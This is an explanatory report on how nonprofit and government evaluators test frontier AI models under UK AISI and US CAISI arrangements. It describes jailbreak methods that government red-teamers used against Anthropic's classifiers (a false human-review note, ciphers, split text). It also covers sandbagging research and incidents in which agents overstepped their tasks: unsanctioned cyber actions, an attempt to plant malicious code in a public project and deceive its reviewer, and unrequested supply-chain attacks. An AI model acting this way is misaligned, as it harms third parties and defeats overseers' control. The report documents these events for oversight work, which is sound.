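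**Conflicts of interest.** The contract defines a conflict as a clash between the supplier's financial or personal duties and its duties to DSIT, "in the reasonable opinion of the Buyer", which is DSIT itself. Many evaluators test models for developers as well as governments, so they would need to know in advance how DSIT views that work.

DSIT can end the Advai contract without giving a reason on 90 days' notice. It can end the contract immediately if Advai embarrasses the department, reduces public trust in it, or changes ownership without approval. Advai can end the contract in far fewer circumstances, mainly if DSIT fails to pay. The embarrassment clause is the most worrying for an evaluator whose job may include criticising government policy. It could make a supplier cautious even if DSIT never used it.

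Advai and Faculty are companies, and other contracts can have different terms. The order form for capture-the-flag tests by the nonprofit Rethink Priorities has special terms on insurance and the break clause but none on ownership, so the general terms of RM6200 cover it. Rethink Priorities told DSIT that none of its information was commercially sensitive, while Faculty listed its fee as sensitive. DSIT removed the prices from the Trail of Bits contract in its *Framework Award Form*.

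### Buying through intermediaries

UK AISI has also paid other organisations to find and manage its evaluators. This suits an institute that wants many small pieces of work quickly, because it signs one large contract and the intermediary deals with the individual suppliers.

In October 2024 DSIT hired Smarter Society, a small company with a London address, to administer a fund for outside evaluations. DSIT (2025) valued the contract at £2.3 million and explained that UK AISI wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". Two weeks after the contract started, UK AISI announced a bounty programme for new tests and for "agent scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. The timing suggests a link, but DSIT's notice doesn't mention the bounty.

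That December, DSIT appointed the British arm of Capgemini, a large consulting firm, as a "Strategic Business Partner" for £1.875 million. UK AISI planned to contract a series of partners to develop evaluations, and DSIT wanted a firm that could support this with "flexibility and pace" (DSIT, 2025).

Both contracts ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the financial year, which gave Capgemini just over three months. Together they were worth £4.175 million, but DSIT didn't say how much of that was for evaluators and how much was for the intermediaries' fees.

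An intermediary can take on much of the paperwork for a small evaluator. But the evaluator may lose direct contact with the institute and may never be named in a public notice. The evaluator's freedom to publish also depends on the intermediary's terms as well as the government's. Intermediaries make it harder to tell how much UK AISI relies on nonprofits, because some could be working for it under Smarter Society's or Capgemini's name.

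### Grants

A grant normally gives the recipient more say over what to study than a contract does, since the applicant writes the proposal. The funder still influences the work by setting the priorities and choosing which proposals to fund.

UK AISI's Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to AI experts anywhere in the world. Applications closed on 1 August 2025. DSIT (2025) said it was most interested in the institute's own priority areas but would also consider other ideas for developing AI safely and securely. The largest grant was one twenty-fifth of the Rethink Priorities contract. It might pay for a small team for a year, but it couldn't sustain a large evaluator.

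The institute had already run a programme on "systemic" safety, which concerns AI's effects on society and infrastructure. It invited researchers from universities, companies and civil society to apply for up to £200,000 and announced 20 awards in April 2025.

The Alignment Project is larger and funds research on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. In February 2026 AISI announced a first group of 60 projects and new funding partners, who brought the total to £27 million. That would average £450,000 per project, though some of the money may be for later rounds. Because partners contribute, a grant isn't purely government money, and an evaluator that refuses funds from developers would need to find out who the partners are before applying.

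UK AISI also funds METR, but METR hasn't said whether the money came as a grant or a contract. A grant for METR's own research would leave it freer than a contract to run tests that UK AISI specified.

### European tenders

The European AI Office split its 2025 tender into lots, so different specialists could win different parts. The whole tender was worth a little under £8 million, and the lot on loss of control made up about a fifth of it. The single Rethink Priorities contract was equal to more than 60% of that total.

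FAR.AI leads the tender's consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its *AI Security & Red-Teaming* describes collaborating with UK AISI and helping several developers improve their safeguards by testing models before and after release. The AI Office therefore gets advice from people who know the developers' defences well. But FAR.AI also works with companies that the office oversees, and it would need to keep its judgement independent of both the companies and the office. METR reduces that problem by refusing payment for its risk assessments of developers.

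### Contracts, grants and unpaid agreements compared

An evaluator choosing between these arrangements has to weigh the money against its control over the work. The table shows the usual pattern, with examples from the British contracts and the American agreements, but individual terms vary.

| | Contract | Grant | Unpaid agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The government pays for specified work: from about £155,000 to £5 million in the Rethink Priorities contracts | The government supports a proposed project: £50,000 to £200,000 from the Challenge Fund | The evaluator covers its own costs; under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can't pay its partner |
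| Control over the work | The government sets the task, often holds weekly meetings and may be able to end the contract early | The applicant designs the project; the government sets priorities and chooses which projects to fund | The two sides agree the work, or the evaluator joins a programme that the government runs |
| Publication rights | The supplier needs consent to disclose confidential information, and may need permission to reuse its own tests | The grant agreement sets the terms, so the applicant should check them before accepting | A CRADA can keep results confidential for up to five years; NIST also limits what consortium members say about the consortium |

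## Getting access to unreleased models

Even a funded evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access. The developer chooses which evaluators get access, when they get it and which version of the model they see.

### What evaluators need and what they get

An evaluator needs a near-final model early enough for the developer to act on the results. It also needs many queries, because it may have to run the same long task many times or spend hours looking for a universal jailbreak. Some nonprofits get both. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. Their tests included METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete and SecureBio's virology test. METR also accepts free usage from AI companies, which helps it run more queries.

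Testing a model for dangerous abilities often requires a version with weaker safeguards or none. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model is able to explain it. Anyone who later got past the safeguard could use that ability. Developers can therefore give testers a "helpful-only" version, which answers harmful requests instead of refusing them.

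Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's press release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026). Anthropic gave both CAISI and UK AISI versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, as described in its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers could work out an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past stronger defences.

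Anthropic also gave the testers early versions of its classifiers, the separate systems that detect and block attempts to misuse a model. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell when a blocked attack had come close to working. They also had documents on the design of the safeguards and a record of known weaknesses.

With this access, the government testers got past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the exchange. They also hid requests in ciphers and split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have fixed only that attack. Anthropic chose which findings to describe, but it had little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product.

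Some evaluators also want the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. This is especially useful in tests for scheming, because a model might write in its reasoning that it suspects it is being tested but not show this in its answer. Neither NIST nor Anthropic mentioned reasoning text when describing what the institutes received, so it is unclear whether it was included.

Technical help from the developer matters because a fault in the test set-up can make a capable model look weak. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the government testers during critical phases and held frequent technical sessions with them. A nonprofit has to negotiate with each developer for the same help, and for access to unprotected models and reasoning text.

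### Developers' agreements with CAISI

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the first two American testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. They covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identified the earlier partnerships as those with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST didn't say which terms had changed.

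Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with the developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The research differs between companies. For example, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a plan to develop better ways to test models for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. Microsoft and NIST intend to build shared datasets and procedures to make these tests easier to repeat.

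The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a tester could compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or cyber-attacks without taking that information out of a secure system. CAISI brings together experts from across the government in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST says that evaluators from other parts of government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This gives CAISI, which has a small budget, access to specialists it doesn't have to employ.

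The agreements remain voluntary, and Tom's Hardware noted in May that CAISI had no permanent legal basis. The White House later finalised a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, which is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

### Developers' agreements with UK AISI

Microsoft announced its British and American agreements together. Microsoft and UK AISI will study how to evaluate high-risk abilities and how well safeguards work against them. They will also study how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, a subject Microsoft didn't include in its plans with CAISI.

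Google DeepMind's memorandum of understanding with UK AISI probably doesn't entitle the institute to any particular model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google uses national institutes, specialist laboratories and civil society groups to stress-test its models. UK AISI also works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and calls those collaborations voluntary in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

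A developer's agreement may not be enough to get access to an unreleased model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

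The British government got the policy reversed within weeks. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would again test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he replied that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI therefore needs the goodwill of the American government as well as the developers.

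### Can an institute share its access?

No public description of these agreements includes a right for an institute to share a developer's model with an outside evaluator or contractor. NIST says evaluators "from across government" may participate and doesn't mention anyone else. This suggests that outsiders need separate permission, but a press release could easily leave out an exception, and the full American agreements don't appear to be public.

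CAISI's agreements with evaluators can't by themselves give evaluators access to unreleased models, because they don't bind a developer that hasn't signed them. The developer would have to consent, either in its agreement with CAISI or in one with the nonprofit. An institute that shared a model without consent would also risk losing access to the developer's next model.

The developer would probably want a confidentiality agreement covering the model and perhaps the results, and the evaluator's staff would need security clearance for classified tests. Nationality could also be an obstacle. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, so a British contractor might have been unable to use them even with clearance from its own government.

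An institute can avoid much of this by having the contractor write the test and the institute's own staff run it. The contractor then doesn't need access to the unreleased model, so the developer has less reason to object. UK AISI's contracts suit this arrangement because the contractor delivers code that the institute then owns or may use.

However, the contractor can't investigate odd behaviour as it appears, may not learn that its test was faulty, and has to take the institute's word for the result. A nonprofit that wants to publish its own judgement of a model will usually need its own access.

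The rules for access to unreleased models are still developing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts, including some from the leading developers.

### Testing a private model with private questions

Developers refuse access partly because they fear losing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers could run the model. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test material in the training of about half of the 31 models examined.

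When an evaluator queries a model through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read the questions. A contract may forbid the developer from keeping them, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that outsiders may find it hard to trust evaluators' independence or results if evaluators lack privacy.

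The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, open-source software that lets one organisation run code on another's private data without seeing the data. OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI have used PySyft to show how outsiders could check a private training dataset (OpenMined, *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*). *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists the privacy methods that OpenMined combines, including secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that even its owner shouldn't be able to look inside.

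#### OpenMined's government projects

In 2023 the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI, announced a partnership with OpenMined and a plan to build infrastructure for AI safety research across governments and research organisations. OpenMined was one of 11 partners, along with Apollo Research, Redwood Research, RAND and ARC Evals (now METR). The announcement did not report any completed tests.

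A test followed in 2024, when OpenMined worked with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used the old public model GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's secret questions.

Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time to move the files, run the test and return the results. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it in an enclave, but neither had put real secrets at risk.

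CAISI's March 2026 cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined covers models, test questions and data that must stay confidential for commercial, data protection or national security reasons. NIST's announcement of the agreement includes no promise to give OpenMined or anyone else access to an unreleased model. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, including ways to measure AI's effects on jobs and productivity, which is a much broader aim than finding dangerous abilities.

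In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that used real confidential material from both the company and the evaluators. The evaluators were AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a nonprofit, and Singapore's government AI safety institute. AVERI used questions from MLCommons, a nonprofit that produces AI tests, while the Singapore institute supplied its own on harmful content in a Singaporean context. Both evaluators could therefore use the same method, and neither had to get access through the other.

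#### How the enclave keeps both sides' secrets

An enclave's protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The chip uses them to create a private key, a code that it signs messages with and that only it should hold. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

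Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt all the enclave's memory, then destroys the key when the enclave stops. If the cloud company running the computer copied the memory, it would get only scrambled data.

The two sides also need to know what software is running inside the enclave. As the enclave loads each layer of software, from the basic start-up code to the testing program, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that layer. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, a process called attestation.

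Before uploading anything, an evaluator makes three checks:

- The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer.
- The report must contain a random number that the evaluator has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
- The fingerprints must match those of software that the evaluator trusts. Ideally it gets the expected values by building the software itself from public source code.

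Each side may want to hide some of its code as well as its data. A developer's code for running the model can reveal how the model works, and an evaluator's scoring code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. But hidden code could copy the other side's secrets and send them out.

Even secret code consists of ordinary small operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and OpenMined's solution relies on this. Each side may redact parts of its code if those parts use only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list. The other side then knows that the hidden code can't send data out, but doesn't learn exactly what the code does.

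#### One test, step by step

In the procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues set out, a test such as AVERI's would go like this:

1. Google DeepMind prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. AVERI prepares its questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
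3. Both ask the enclave for a signed report on its software and check it.
4. If their programs must fit together closely, each can upload a fake version of its model or questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real files and code, with any secret parts of the code redacted.
6. Each reviews the other's visible code, confirms that the hidden parts passed the check, and approves the test.
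7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides chose in advance.

The pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons, cyber-attacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Google didn't see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. If the staff had found a serious failure, they would have had to reveal something about it before Google could fix it.

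#### What the two sides must still trust

Both sides have to trust the chips' manufacturers. If a manufacturer leaked its secret keys or worked with the cloud company against the users, the protection would fail. Some of the lowest-level software on the chips is also closed, so outsiders can't inspect it. Researchers have broken into earlier enclaves by exploiting flaws in their hardware, and large groups of chips may leak information through the timing of their messages to one another.

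AVERI had to trust Google more than the general design requires, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the attestation report. Enclaves are meant to protect users from the cloud company, but here that company was also the one AVERI wanted to hide its questions from.

Some of Google's private code ran without inspection or a check against the agreed list, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint.

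The pilot made it much harder for Google to see the evaluator's test prompts, but AVERI still relied on Google's uninspected code and on its attestation service. Isaac and colleagues' claim that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong.

An evaluator also has to trust that the developer has loaded the right model. The enclave can confirm which software is running, but the weights are secret, so the evaluator can't inspect them to tell whether the developer will release the same version. Checking this would require a way to compare the tested weights with those in the final product.

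The method hasn't yet handled the hardest cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was already public and small enough to run on one chip, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing power. Open-ended red teaming may also be awkward, because both sides must approve the code before it runs and testers often change their approach after each answer.

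Double-blind testing removes one good reason for a developer to refuse a test, the risk to its weights. It could also help an institute that wants to involve a nonprofit, because the nonprofit could run its own questions without receiving the model or showing those questions to anyone. Even with a perfect enclave, though, the developer could still refuse, because it would have to load the model and approve the test.

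## Testing the same model together or side by side

Evaluators with access to the same model can divide the work in several ways. In a shared test, two or more evaluators agree on the tasks and settings and produce one set of results. In parallel tests, each evaluator uses its own tasks and reaches its own conclusion. In a reanalysis, one evaluator repeats the calculations on data another has collected, perhaps with different assumptions.

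A partner in a shared test can spot a wrongly scored answer or a badly configured computer. But if both partners trust a bad task, they will report the same wrong result. Parallel tests can expose a bad task, because the other evaluator doesn't use it. When the results differ, though, the cause may be hard to find, since the tasks, the settings and even the model version may all have differed. A reanalysis takes little work and needs no access to the model. It can catch calculation mistakes and show how far a conclusion depends on a statistical choice, but it can't fix badly collected data.

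A model could defeat all of these arrangements by hiding its abilities from every tester, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models could sometimes sandbag when testers prompted them to, but reported no evidence that they did so unprompted. That month UK AISI also published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging. The comparison used an "auditing game", in which one team typically hides a flaw in some models and a second team tries to identify those models.

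### UK AISI's view of third-party evaluators

In October 2024, UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that outside testers, whether governments or nonprofits, could check developers' claims without sharing their conflicts of interest, including when choosing which risks to examine. But it considered the science too young for any outside test to certify a model as safe. One reason is that testers can't be sure they have seen the best a model can do, because a better prompt, a new software tool or further training might improve its performance.

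The institute welcomed having many testers approach the same problems from different angles. Yet it chose its own subjects partly to avoid duplicating others' work. Avoiding duplication lets a small field cover more risks, but leaves more results unchecked.

Time before a release is short, so UK AISI was piloting tiered testing. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. A worrying result leads to another week or two of manual work. A large jump in ability leads to expert red teaming and sometimes studies with human participants, which can take several more weeks. UK AISI acknowledged that the automated tests could miss a dangerous ability, in which case nobody would start the longer ones. A nonprofit running different tests at the same time is one way to reduce that risk.

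### Shared tests

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, access to models and staff. They then tested two models together before release, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and UK AISI announced the results in November and December. METR, a nonprofit, published its own evaluation of both models on 31 January 2025.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Testing an open model doesn't require the developer's cooperation, so a nonprofit can run its own tests. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the developers' involvement.

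Larger groups of governments also run exercises through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while UK AISI led on cybersecurity. Singapore's part tested, in nine languages, how safely models behaved as agents and how well other models judged that behaviour. The participants mainly wanted to compare methods, so the results are weak evidence of which model was safer. The exercise could still expose a fault that an institute working alone might miss, such as an automated judge that works well in English and badly in another language.

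Governments led both parts of that exercise. Outside organisations appear more often in UK AISI's research projects, though many of them aren't nonprofit evaluators. UK AISI studied attacks that insert harmful material into a model's training data with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research charity. They concluded that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. UK AISI also paid Epoch AI to interview researchers about automating their work.

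The company Irregular and UK AISI studied how a test's token budget, which limits how much text a model can process while it works, affects results. They found that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. If two partners agreed on a small budget, both would underestimate the model, and neither would have a result that showed the mistake.

UK AISI built Zero Energy, one of its hardest tests, with the American security company SpecterOps. The test simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. Even so, a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The institute disclosed the mistake with the results in December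 2026.

### Parallel tests of two OpenAI models

The nonprofit METR and the government institute UK AISI both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model. METR published its evaluation on 26 June, and UK AISI used the model in several cyber tests later that year. OpenAI and UK AISI also compared it with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The figures for simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the real target relies on, come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

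| Tester | What it measured | Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Length of task the model can complete | Access from OpenAI | A figure that METR called not robust | Not in this evaluation |
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target on a hard or impossible task | GPT-5.6 Sol ran without production safeguards | 48% | 0% |
| UK AISI | Completing a supply-chain attack that nobody asked for, in a simulation | OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
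| UK AISI | Taking control of the Zero Energy network | Safeguards disabled | Failed every run | Succeeded in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours |

METR and UK AISI measured different aspects of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, so their results are useful together but can't confirm or contradict each other.

The tests by OpenAI and UK AISI are much closer in subject, but they rank the two models in opposite orders. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model", citing the fall from 48% to 0%. UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

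Ability may explain part of the difference. UK AISI counted completed attacks, so a weaker model could score well by trying and failing. The Zero Energy results support this, because Astra could take over a network that GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take over. But greater ability can't explain why Astra never overstepped in OpenAI's test, so the test situations must have mattered too. OpenAI designed its test in response to the Hugging Face break-in, and a model can behave well in situations like that one and badly in others.

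Both results can be correct. OpenAI's 0% supports a narrow claim about one kind of test, while UK AISI's 29.2% rules out the broader claim that Astra stays within its limits. Without UK AISI's test, readers would have seen only the developer's reassuring figure.

Results also depend on how long testers let a model run. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took more than 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped each run after a day would have recorded mostly failures. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even a full success was limited evidence, because the network had automated protection but no human defenders and was smaller and tidier than a real company's.

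Parallel tests can also agree. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes how outside researchers tried to measure how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. They estimated that it was probably 15 to 40 minutes of human working time, and UK AISI estimated 30 minutes. The institute used only mathematics and the researchers used a broader set of tasks, so a single bad task is unlikely to have caused the agreement. Still, Astra had nearly reached the top of the researchers' test, and their full range was 8 minutes to an hour, so many different results would have counted as agreement.

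### Reanalysing METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and the analysis code, so anyone can redo the calculation.

METR first has people do the tasks, or estimates how long they would take. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

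P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^k must equal one quarter. If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. METR repeats this for many models and fits a trend of horizon against release date, which gives the horizon's doubling time.

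In January 2026 METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, at 50% success. That May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. To turn a doubling time into yearly growth, divide a year by it and raise 2 to that power:

- METR: 365 / 89 = 4.1 doublings a year, and 2^4.1 is about 17.
- UK AISI: 12 / 4.2 = 2.9 doublings a year, and 2^2.9 is about 7.

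One estimate implies that horizons grow 17-fold in a year, and the other implies 7-fold growth. The gap looks large because growth compounds. A difference of about 1.2 doublings a year multiplies the result by 2.4.

The two figures describe different success rates, but that probably isn't the main reason they differ. If k stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same speed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also notes that the two have improved at similar rates. The starting year makes a much bigger difference, as METR's own results show:

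| Calculation | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2024 | 50% | 89 days | about 17-fold |
| METR, models since 2023 | 50% | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| METR, models since 2019 | 50% | 196 days | about 3.6-fold |
| UK AISI, using METR's data | 80% | 4.2 months (about 128 days) | about 7-fold |

METR's estimate for models since 2023 is within a few days of UK AISI's, despite the different success rates. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 raises METR's figure from 7 to 17. Both figures can correctly describe the same data. A forecast depends on whether the faster recent growth will last, which can't be determined from either calculation.

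The 17-fold figure is also the less robust of the two. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about 10-fold growth a year. METR updated its estimates for only 14 models in January, so a few recent models have a large effect on the trend. The measurements for those models are also uncertain. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

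Any problem in the original data also affects a reanalysis. Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistically neat, with automatic scoring and few penalties for mistakes. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. UK AISI's recalculation can't resolve these objections because it uses the same numbers.

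Applying METR's method to new tasks is a better check. UK AISI did this with its own cyber tasks and found in December 2025 that the time horizon was doubling roughly every eight months or faster. It relied on experts' estimates of task length, a weakness it shares with METR's work. By May 2026, UK AISI had found that the doubling was speeding up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. These results support METR's finding of rapid, accelerating growth, but not the exact rate.

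METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026, using a new set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the abilities were also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review, said that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on work that required judgement. METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 7-fold or 17-fold yearly increase therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers and should not be extended to research as a whole.

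For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and list what was missing, but UK AISI couldn't repeat the analysis from the published version, as it had with METR's time horizons.

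### Everyone using Inspect

METR and UK AISI now run many of their tests on Inspect, an open-source framework that UK AISI released in April 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, chooses how to prompt the model and which tools it may use, and sets the scoring rules. Inspect then runs the model through the tasks. It can handle long conversations and use another model to grade the answers. UK AISI has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, tools for isolating agents from other computers, and software for searching the long records of what agents did.

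A common framework makes it easier to repeat another group's test or hand over code. It also saves a nonprofit from building and maintaining its own system. Before moving to Inspect, METR had built and maintained its own system, Vivaria, since 2023.

During the move, METR ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These figures have wide margins of error, but in a more sensitive task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR suspected that Vivaria's prompts and tools had suited those two models slightly better. On the newer set of tasks, the three models METR tried got almost the same results in both systems.

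The differences were small, and METR attributed most of the change in its January estimates to the new tasks and random variation. But METR could measure the differences only because it had two systems. If every evaluator used Inspect, a fault in it could push all their results in the same direction, so that they wrongly appeared to confirm each other. Open code makes such a fault easier to find. Evaluators could also rerun a sample of important tests on different software, as METR did.

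METR relies on UK AISI in a small way because it uses Inspect. But METR can copy and change the code, so Inspect gives the institute much less influence over METR than a developer has by controlling access to its models.

### Accidents during tests

In 2026 some tests went wrong and affected people who were not part of them. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cyber evaluations. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations and had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards.

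Anthropic searched the records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that the search flagged. This process found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the process worked, but four cases are a small test for a search of that size, and Anthropic was using its own model to look for its own models' misconduct.

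UK AISI's accident in July 2026 was different because it had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

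Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs. These counts aren't reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

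UK AISI found several faults in its own design. Some prompts contained a mistake that led agents to believe they could finish only by going beyond the intended task, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The institute also hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted. UK AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

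UK AISI has since begun requiring staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 1 October UK AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work, and later that month its own study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

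UK AISI worked with both developers on the investigation, and Anthropic planned a separate assessment of its model's behaviour. The institute also planned an independent review by METR, and the two were still agreeing its scope when the institute disclosed the accident. METR had relevant experience because it had published an investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in August, but in this review it would be judging one of its own funders.

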